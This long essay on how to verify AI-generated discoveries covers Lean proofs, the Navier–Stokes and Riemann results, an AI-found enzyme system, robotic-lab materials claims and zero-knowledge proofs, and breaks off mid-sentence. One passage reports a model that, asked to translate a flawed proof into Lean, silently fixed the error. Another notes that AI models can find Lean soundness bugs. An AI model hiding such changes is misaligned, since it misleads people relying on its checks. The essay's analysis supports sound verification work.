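The second rule turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 1) + 1, and then into ((2 + 0) + 1) + 1. The first rule turns 2 + 0 into 2. That leaves 2 with 1 added twice, which is 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the file.

A small part of the proof assistant Lean, called the kernel, checks whether a proof is correct. It treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the object's type from a fixed set of rules and compares it with the statement. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, whatever method it used, because the kernel checks the proof itself.

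Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, but a file can add more. Lean can list all the axioms a theorem uses. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested how a Lean file can mislead. All the test files pass Lean's ordinary build, even though all but one honest example appear to prove either that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 1 is prime.

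| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Adding "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom | The list of axioms |
| Leaving the proof unfinished | A warning and the list of axioms |
| Switching off the kernel's check | Running the stored proof through the kernel again |
| Using a number system that contains only one number | Reading the statement |
| Giving the plus sign a new meaning | Reading the definitions |
| Defining "prime" so that it includes 1 | Reading the definitions |

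Software can catch the added axiom, the unfinished proof and the disabled kernel. The other tricks pass every automated check because their proofs are valid, but those proofs establish something different from what a reader would assume.

### What the formal statement leaves to people

A wrong definition can make a theorem trivial. Suppose someone defines a prime like this:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
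```

In words, p is prime if any number d that divides p is either 1 or p itself. This definition doesn't exclude 1, so 1 counts as prime. Since 1 divides everything, proving that every number above 1 has a prime factor becomes very easy. Lean would accept this proof, although it proves nothing about real primes.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows how a true theorem can become false when it is written in Lean. He states Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines, as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove the statement, but errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

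The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and he thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence against a random mistake in the statement, which would probably have made the theorem false, but weaker evidence against a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

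Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one advertised. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Seven specialists warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. One reason to take the warning seriously is that a mistake in a definition nobody has read will carry over into later proofs that use it.

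### Navier–Stokes: a proved theorem and a separate written proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys these equations must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The company released a written proof and a Lean version with its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so anyone with a suitable computer could start checking at once. *OpenAI Unleashed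 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize. The company still stood to gain a great deal of prestige, but nobody had to grant it anything before checking the result.

The Lean check established the theorem, but it did not establish that the written proof was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show the difference with a simple example. They gave an OpenAI model a bad proof that

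x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The bad proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the factored form gives −1 and the original gives 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in this range. When asked to translate the bad argument into Lean, the model corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original was sound.

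Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version uses five, which makes its result weaker. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs referees. Refereeing matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse the proof's intermediate steps, since Lean may have checked only a weaker version of the step they need.

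They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, which rules out a perfect automatic translator. Specialists can still compare one proof with one translation, as they did themselves, though they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

The theorem's wording also matters. OpenAI used forcing, in which the mathematician chooses an outside force that acts on the fluid. The official prize problem allows this, but people who hear that the equations "blow up" may assume that no outside force is involved. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed a breakdown without any outside force as a separate result in November.

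### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's AI system Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At 20 pages a day, a referee would need 34 years to read that much.

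Most claims of this kind deserve little attention. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. If 1 in 10,000 such claims is true, passing a check makes a claim 99% likely to be true only if the check accepts fewer than about one in a million false proofs, and no human referee is that reliable.

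Buzzard published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code eight days before the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers each of them.

1. *Is the statement right?* Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted it. In words, it says that if the zeta function is zero at some complex number other than 1 and the well-understood points −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of that number is ½.
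2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Someone could have altered a definition somewhere in the 17 million lines. The checkers therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. *Could a fault in Lean have let a false proof through?* Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

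Compiling the code takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Once the code was compiled, one checker accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds. The communities certified the result the day after its release.

The worry about faults in Lean was serious. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug, since fixed, that made Lean show a bogus proof as checked. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, though he had not seen an AI agent exploit one in Lean without being told to. In response, he wrote con-leche, the faster of the two checkers. It comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound.

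Independent checking is also easier here than in most of science. Andrew Sutherland at MIT and then Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon had independently compiled the code for the Riemann proof before the joint certificate appeared. But when Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the proof's 13 million lines, and he had to borrow a machine from Anthropic to check it.

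In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager*, a group interested in secure software bets that within a year an AI-written Lean proof will turn out to be flawed after experts have believed it for at least 48 hours. The Riemann certificate took about half that time. But the group has in mind a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean, and the Riemann proof was unusually well protected against both. The group is more likely to win with a theorem whose definitions are new.

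On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One specialist had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil announced that readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof. The AI proof was hundreds of times longer but much easier to settle, because it was already in a form a kernel could read.

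### 3SUM: when only a proof can show the difference

Computer scientists had long assumed that two problems have no substantially faster solution than the obvious one. In 3SUM, a computer searches a list of n numbers for three that add up to zero, which takes roughly n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, it finds the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which takes roughly n³ steps. Many arguments that other problems are hard depend on these assumptions.

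In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that both assumptions are false. An internal Anthropic model had produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

Nobody could have confirmed this by timing the new method. Ignoring overheads, it speeds up 3SUM by a factor of n^0.0008 for a list of n numbers, which is about 1% for a million numbers. The list would need more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method was twice as fast, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The claim is about what happens as lists grow without limit, so it needs a proof.

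The two specialists simplified and strengthened the argument, which they could hardly have done without following it closely. Rewriting a proof this way gives less assurance about each step than a proof assistant's kernel does, but it produces a proof that other people can learn from.

### Correct but not understood

Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He thought the paper might help the field if it were seriously rewritten. Both comments appear in Landymore's *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents…* (2026).

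Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had anticipated this complaint five days before the announcement, warning that an AI might solve the problem in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances" (Tao, 2026). Engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well enough, so he expected the bare answer to change little in practice. The problem was valuable mainly for the methods people might have invented while trying to solve it.

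One reply is that knowing a result is correct is valuable even without understanding why. Number theorists have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. All of those became unconditional on 20 November, even though nobody yet understands why the hypothesis holds. A certificate also makes it less risky to spend years trying to understand a proof, because readers already know that the proof is correct. People who spent years on Mochizuki's papers had no such assurance and may have been studying a mistake.

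Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, doubts that the two can be kept so far apart, because people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. He has a point, since choosing the right formal statement already takes understanding. But his objection is mainly a reason to keep studying a proof after a computer has accepted it, as some mathematicians have done. By November, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used AI to write a readable proof, also checked in Lean, that an idealised fluid without viscosity can break down. Similarly, Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and simplified it, though they didn't fully understand it when they began.

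An unreadable proof is worth a lot for the Riemann hypothesis, because many other results depend on the answer, but much less for the Navier–Stokes problem, where mathematicians mostly wanted new ideas. An institution that wants to understand a result has to ask for an explanation separately, because a Lean certificate can be complete without one.

### Who deserves the credit

The evening before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster revealed that he and Alpöge had proved a related breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and used the same method on Navier–Stokes. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Sebastien Bubeck denied any influence and said the company had found its own Euler proof by totally different means.

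Both sides agree that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and that OpenAI developed it after the date when Buckmaster says the news reached the company. The similarity alone is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have read the earlier work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who invented the approach. The timing is more suggestive, but it can't show what OpenAI knew. Dated records of the agents' instructions would help establish that.

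The dispute doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, because a kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it and wherever the idea came from. But it does matter to anyone judging what OpenAI's system can do. Lean checked the theorem but did not check OpenAI's claim that its agents found the proof unaided in 88 hours. An institution that added the result to the system's track record would also be relying on OpenAI's account of how the proof was found.

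### Which claims can take this form

A proof assistant can settle a claim if people can state it precisely, using definitions they have checked, and if it follows from accepted axioms by logic alone. Such claims include theorems, claims about how fast an algorithm must run or whether a program meets a written specification, and some results in cryptography, such as the machine-checked work on lattice systems that Anthropic published in November 2026.

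Translating proofs into a formal language used to be the main obstacle, as Hales's 11 years of work show. But *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now offers instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. A journal or ministry that receives a surprising proof can therefore reasonably ask the claimant for a Lean version, so that the claimant does most of the checking. The institution still has to run independent checkers and find someone competent to read the formal statement. Reading it takes little work if the definitions are already in Mathlib, but a lot if they fill thousands of new lines.

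A proof alone cannot settle claims about the physical world. OpenAI's theorem shows that the equations can stop describing a real fluid, not that water can reach infinite speed, which is impossible. Only measurement can show how well the equations describe a real fluid the rest of the time. Similarly, a proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification covers every possible attack.

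A health ministry could ask for a formal proof that a drug will work if it blocks a certain enzyme and the disease depends on that enzyme. The proof might be useful because it would list every assumption behind the AI's conclusion. But the ministry would still have to test those assumptions in a laboratory and then in patients.

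## AI discoveries that need laboratory tests

Only an experiment can show whether an enzyme works in a living cell or whether a furnace has produced a new material, and AI systems can suggest far more experiments than laboratories can run. In September 2026, about 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude took less than a day to find an odd pattern in the DNA of some viruses. More than a month later, Anthropic still did not know what the pattern was for.

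### A repeating pattern beside a known enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented the discovery as an early result from the company's new biology laboratory. AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The viruses involved are phages, which infect bacteria.

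*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which one agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it. In 21.5 hours, the agents recovered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

One report concerned an enzyme that earlier studies had identified. The agent found that the enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a run of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

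The announcement combined three claims, which cost very different amounts to check. The costs here are rough estimates.

| Claim | How to test it | Cost | State at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern exists | Count the repeats and look for RNA copied from them | Hours at a computer, then days or weeks in a laboratory | Well supported |
| It is new | Search the literature and ask specialists what they have not published | Days, if the specialists cooperate | Disputed |
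| It matters | Find out what the enzyme, the partner and the RNA do | Months or years in a laboratory | Unknown |

Anyone with the phage's DNA sequence can count the repeats. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that cells copy the array into distinct short RNAs. In another group's published data, these RNAs made up up to 8% of a phage's RNA 15 minutes after it infected a bacterium. The array is therefore active during infection, but these results do not show what it does.

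### Who saw it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had already found the pattern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). He said he had first come across the enzymes in 2022, and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. The team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that material.

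Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. But he maintains that "it is essentially the same finding".

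Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic is talking about published work and Mestre about drafts that nobody outside his team could have searched. A neutral specialist could settle much of the dispute by comparing his dated drafts with Anthropic's paper, under a promise of confidentiality. Finding out whether Claude had learned from the drafts would be harder, because someone independent would have to inspect Anthropic's training data.

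Mestre's objection weakens the claim that the pattern is new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also told the Times that many people in the field know about these systems. But the objection strengthens the claim that the pattern exists, because if Claude never saw Mestre's drafts, two groups found the same repeats separately.

There is a similar argument about some phages that researchers designed with an AI model trained on genetic sequences. The phages work, but the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that they are not really novel. The post compares the model to one that writes about a man and an albatross after being trained on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*. Growing a phage shows that it works, but someone has to compare it with the phages in the model's training data to find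 out how new it is.

### What a repeat is worth

Other biologists objected that finding such a pattern is routine. Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute. The magazine thought the agents had done grunt work rather than made a discovery, but accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate science.

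The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but biologists took until 2007 to show by experiment that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and until 2012 to turn the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. *TIGR-Tas*, by Faure, Saito and colleagues, also describes a repeat array with a protein beside it, which they found in phages and parasitic bacteria by searching databases. But they could say what the system does. It uses RNA as a guide to particular stretches of DNA.

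Anthropic's reported enzyme discovery still needs laboratory tests. The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, suggests that the array's RNAs may direct the enzyme. But Yoon and colleagues write that they have not shown the enzyme to be active, as Bot Mutiny points out. 张 (2026) writes in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* that experiments still have to establish what the RNAs target, what the partner protein does and how the system is controlled.

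Anthropic is optimistic mainly because only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. If there are five, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates probability from past outcomes, would give the next one a 6 in 7 chance of doing something similar. But the count includes only systems whose function biologists have already worked out. It leaves out those that turned out to be useless or that nobody studied, so the real chance is probably much lower.

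Anthropic posted the preprint on the biology server bioRxiv on 11 October. It last revised its announcement on 28 October and still described the function as unknown. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the preprint for the company, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating. His assessment is a good reason to fund the next experiment, but it doesn't show that ART will be useful.

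### A robotic laboratory and 41 disputed materials

A laboratory test can verify a claim only if someone interprets the result correctly. In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 targets that calculations suggested would be stable. The team used software to choose the recipes and robots to mix and heat the powders. It also relied on software to determine from X-ray measurements whether each product matched its target.

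The X-ray method works because atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. The first strong reflection, or peak, comes where

wavelength = 2 × repeat distance × sine of the angle

Each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. To identify a sample, researchers calculate the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one.

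Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues reanalyzed A-Lab's data and concluded that none of the materials was new. In some cases the software's fit was too poor to identify the product, and in others the product was a known compound. The most common problem was disorder, which affected about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

In the calculated structures, each element had its own positions in the crystal. In a hot furnace, similar metals often share positions at random, and chemists had already made many of these disordered versions. Suppose a predicted crystal has alternating layers of two metals, 0.4 nanometres apart. Its structure repeats every 0.8 nanometres, and X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres give a first peak at 5.5°. If the metals mix at random, all the layers are alike, so the structure repeats every 0.4 nanometres and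 the first peak moves to 11.1°.

So a pattern with no peak at 5.5° is not evidence for the predicted material. Some pairs of metals scatter X-rays almost equally, which can make the peak too faint to see, but in that case this measurement can't distinguish the new material from the old one.

Ceder answered that a human could analyse the data better than the software had, but that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a reasonable defence of the robots, which did carry out the syntheses, but it does little to justify the word "new". The critique appeared in *PRX Energy* in March 2024.

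Critics could check the measurements from Ceder's team without running their own experiments because the team had published them. Two physicists had similarly found Schön's duplicated curves by reading his papers. An institution that pays for an automated experiment should also pay someone independent to check the measurements.

Companies have kept investing in robotic laboratories since then. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences. It describes these laboratories as expensive, suitable for only some fields and at an early stage.

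### Choosing 30 experiments from 1,000 candidates

Google DeepMind points out that even automated laboratories cannot speed up the tests themselves, because cells take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where results can be checked relatively quickly, such as mathematics.

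Some biology is also quick to check. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 targets and succeeded with 14 in tests by two outside laboratories. Those tests had to show only that the proteins stuck, whereas finding out what an unfamiliar enzyme does is much more open-ended.

Suppose a research institute receives 1,000 candidate findings from AI systems, of which 2% are true, and can afford 30 experiments. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.6 true ones on average. It could instead use an automated screen to discard the weakest candidates. The number of experiments it needs for each true finding is then

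1 + (false candidates that pass / true candidates that pass)

This is a simplified form of an equation in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The figures in the table apply when the institute picks at random among the candidates that pass.

| Screen | True candidates that pass | False candidates that pass | Experiments per true finding | True findings from 30 experiments |
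|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Rejects 10% of true and 90% of false | 18 | 98 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Rejects 10% of true and 97% of false | 18 | 29 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| Rejects 50% of true and 99% of false | 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 10, after about 20 experiments |

The last screen rejects half of the true findings, but the institute still ends up with more than twice as many as it would using the screen that rejects 90% of false ones. With only 30 experiments, it could not test most of the candidates that pass the gentler screen. With 150 experiments, the gentler screen would be better, because the institute could test every candidate that passed and find all 18 true ones among them.

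Screening also makes a positive result more believable. Suppose each experiment never misses a true finding but wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. Without a screen, 30 experiments would confirm about 0.6 true findings and 1.5 false ones, so most confirmed findings would be false. With the 90% screen, they would confirm about 4.7 true findings and 1.3 false ones.

### Finding errors and confirming them separately

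Nie and colleagues designed a screen, OSVerify, with two AI components. The first looks for possible errors in a solution. It examines the whole text, then divides it in two, divides the halves again and examines each piece. This produces many suspected errors, some of which are not real. The second component checks each suspected error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects a solution if it confirms even one serious error.

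Judging a specific alleged error should be easier than judging a long argument. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same AI model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific alleged errors.

Nie and colleagues tested the method on mathematical problems with known answers, which they hid from the screen. They compared it with a simpler method in which a model judges each solution many times and the judgments count as votes. Both methods could reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. The table shows results for one of the models they tested, and the last column applies the same rates to the institute's 1,000 candidates.

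| Problems | Method | Invalid solutions rejected | True findings from 30 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Voting | 38% | 0.9 |
| Competition | OSVerify | 70% | 1.8 |
| Competition | OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 4.7 |
| Research | Voting | 36% | 0.9 |
| Research | OSVerify | 58% | 1.3 |
| Research | OSVerify with extra training | 62% | 1.5 |

On research problems, even the trained version would leave the institute running about 20 experiments for each true finding. Nie and colleagues used weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve, so stronger models might do better. Outside the benchmarks, the method found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues examined. It also helped a problem-solving system prove three open conjectures, and experts then confirmed the proofs.

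It is less clear how well the method would work in biology. A careful reader could find the error in a flawed proof, but a report on a new enzyme can be soundly reasoned and still be wrong about what the enzyme does. A screen of this kind could catch a misread sequence, a missing control or an earlier paper that described the same system, but it could not establish whether ART edits DNA.

### Measuring what the screen throws away

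A screen may err most often on the most original ideas. Google DeepMind acknowledges that agents tuned for caution can end up favoring what people already know. The institute would therefore want to know how many true findings its screen rejects, and which kinds.

The institute can check how often its screen rejects true candidates by mixing in, say, 40 findings that it already knows to be true but that the AI cannot have read about. A screen that rejects 10% of true findings should discard about four of them, and one that rejects half should discard about 20. This blind test needs no new experiments, and the institute would learn more from it than from testing a few rejected candidates. The screen that rejects 10% of true candidates and 90% of false ones discards 884 in all, of which only two are true, so five experiments on random rejects would have about a 1% chance of finding a true one.

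Unpublished results are ideal for this kind of test. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates hypotheses. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, with his own unpublished answer ranked first. Surprised, he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. The strength of the test also depends on how much his earlier papers had hinted at the answer. Mestre's drafts might have provided a similar test of Claude if his team had not already shared its unpublished work with the model.

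### Paying for more experiments

Google DeepMind wants governments to open public research facilities to people who need to test AI-generated ideas, and to invest in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a network of these laboratories. If the institute kept its 90% screen, doubling its experiments from 30 to 60 would raise the yield from 4.7 true findings to 9.3. Improving the screen to reject 97% of false candidates would raise the yield to 11.4 with the original 30 experiments. The better investment depends on the price of each, but in fields where no screen works well, more experiments may be the only option.

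A few laboratory tests can identify promising drugs without showing that an AI chooses candidates better than a human expert. At Stanford, Gary Peltz was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. Those two drugs deserve further study. But the result is only weak evidence that the AI chose better than Peltz, because if two of the five drugs worked and the AI had no special skill, both would still be among its three picks 30% of the time.

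Google DeepMind has an interest in the policy it recommends, since its agents become more useful if governments pay for the experiments. But the money would be for testing claims, not acting on them, and the company also funds some independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce. Governments that take its advice could keep the testing independent by choosing the laboratories themselves and publishing failures as well as successes.

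## Google's hidden quantum algorithm: proving a result without showing it

Publishing a result makes it easier to check, but some results are dangerous to publish. In March 2026 a team led by Google's quantum computing group announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of encryption using far fewer resources. The team kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Human researchers made this discovery, but an AI company with a dangerous result could use the same procedure.

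### The claim and the reasons for hiding it

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic, software updates and electronic passports. Each user has a private key, a very large number, and a public key computed from it. Computing the public key is easy, but an ordinary computer using any published method would take far too long to recover the private key from it. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do it.

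The difficulty of doing so depends mainly on the number of qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take either 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier method needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

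These are logical qubits, each made from many unreliable physical ones. Google reported a twentyfold saving in physical qubits, from an earlier estimate of about 9 million, on a different type of hardware, to under 500,000. Bischoff mistakenly applies this saving to logical qubits in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*.

This was a bundled claim because the paper also urged every vulnerable cryptocurrency to switch to quantum-resistant encryption without delay. The team had previously published in full its methods for breaking another kind of encryption, but now thought it prudent to stop. Google Research consulted the US government about how to share the result, according to its *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*. People who find ordinary software flaws often keep the details secret for a few months while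 the maker fixes the software. Replacing a cryptocurrency's encryption takes much longer, and the team argued that this justified withholding the method.

Publishing an estimate without proof could also do harm. A cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so someone who had bet on a fall in its price could profit from a false alarm. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that unsubstantiated estimates could themselves be an attack, and they offered the proof partly for that reason.

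### How a proof can hide the answer

In a small example of such a proof, the public key is the remainder after raising 5 to the power of the private key and dividing by 23. If the private key is 6, the public key is 8, because 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8.

A prover who knows the private key can convince a verifier of this without revealing it. They repeat the following round:

1. The prover picks a secret random number from 0 to 21, say 10, and sends the remainder of 5¹⁰, which is 9.
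2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals the random number, 10. The verifier confirms that 5¹⁰ leaves 9.
4. On tails, the prover reveals the random number plus the private key, 16. The verifier confirms that 5¹⁶ leaves the same remainder as 9 × 8, the number from step 1 times the public key. Both leave 3.

(If the sum in step 4 reaches 22, the prover subtracts 22, because the remainders repeat every 22 powers.)

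A cheat who does not know the key can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both. Anyone who had both answers could subtract one from the other and get the key. Each round therefore catches a cheat at least half the time:

chance that a cheat survives n rounds ≤ 1/2ⁿ

That is about 1 in 1,000 after 10 rounds, 1 in a million after 20 and 1 in a trillion after 40.

The verifier learns nothing about the key, because each round reveals either the random number or the sum of that number and the key, never both. Either one alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 21. With numbers this small, the verifier could find the key by trying all 22 possibilities, but a real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

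This is an interactive proof, in which the verifier's unpredictable questions make up for knowing less than the prover. Readers of a published proof can't toss coins to choose the questions, so the prover feeds everything committed so far into a hash function and uses the output as the coin tosses. A hash function turns any file into a string of digits that nobody can predict without running the function. But a cheating prover can keep starting again until the tosses are favorable. A computer can make a million attempts quickly, so 20 rounds are no longer enough. Designers usually aim for a chance of about 1 in 10³⁸ that a given attempt at cheating succeeds.

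### What Google's proof established

Shor's method spends nearly all its effort on one calculation, adding two points on a curve, which Google's version does 28 times. The secret was a circuit, or list of quantum operations, for this calculation. Google's team wrote a program that takes a circuit as input and checks it as follows:

1. It computes a hash of the circuit. Publishing this fingerprint commits the team to one circuit.
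2. It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuit uses only certain kinds of operation.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if a count is too high or an answer is wrong.

The team then ran this program inside SP1, software that can prove a program ran correctly without revealing its input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two hidden numbers and outputs 5. The proof shows that the prover supplied two numbers with that sum, but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

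For its circuit with the fewest qubits, Google proved that it had at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates and gave the right answer on all 9,024 inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of at most

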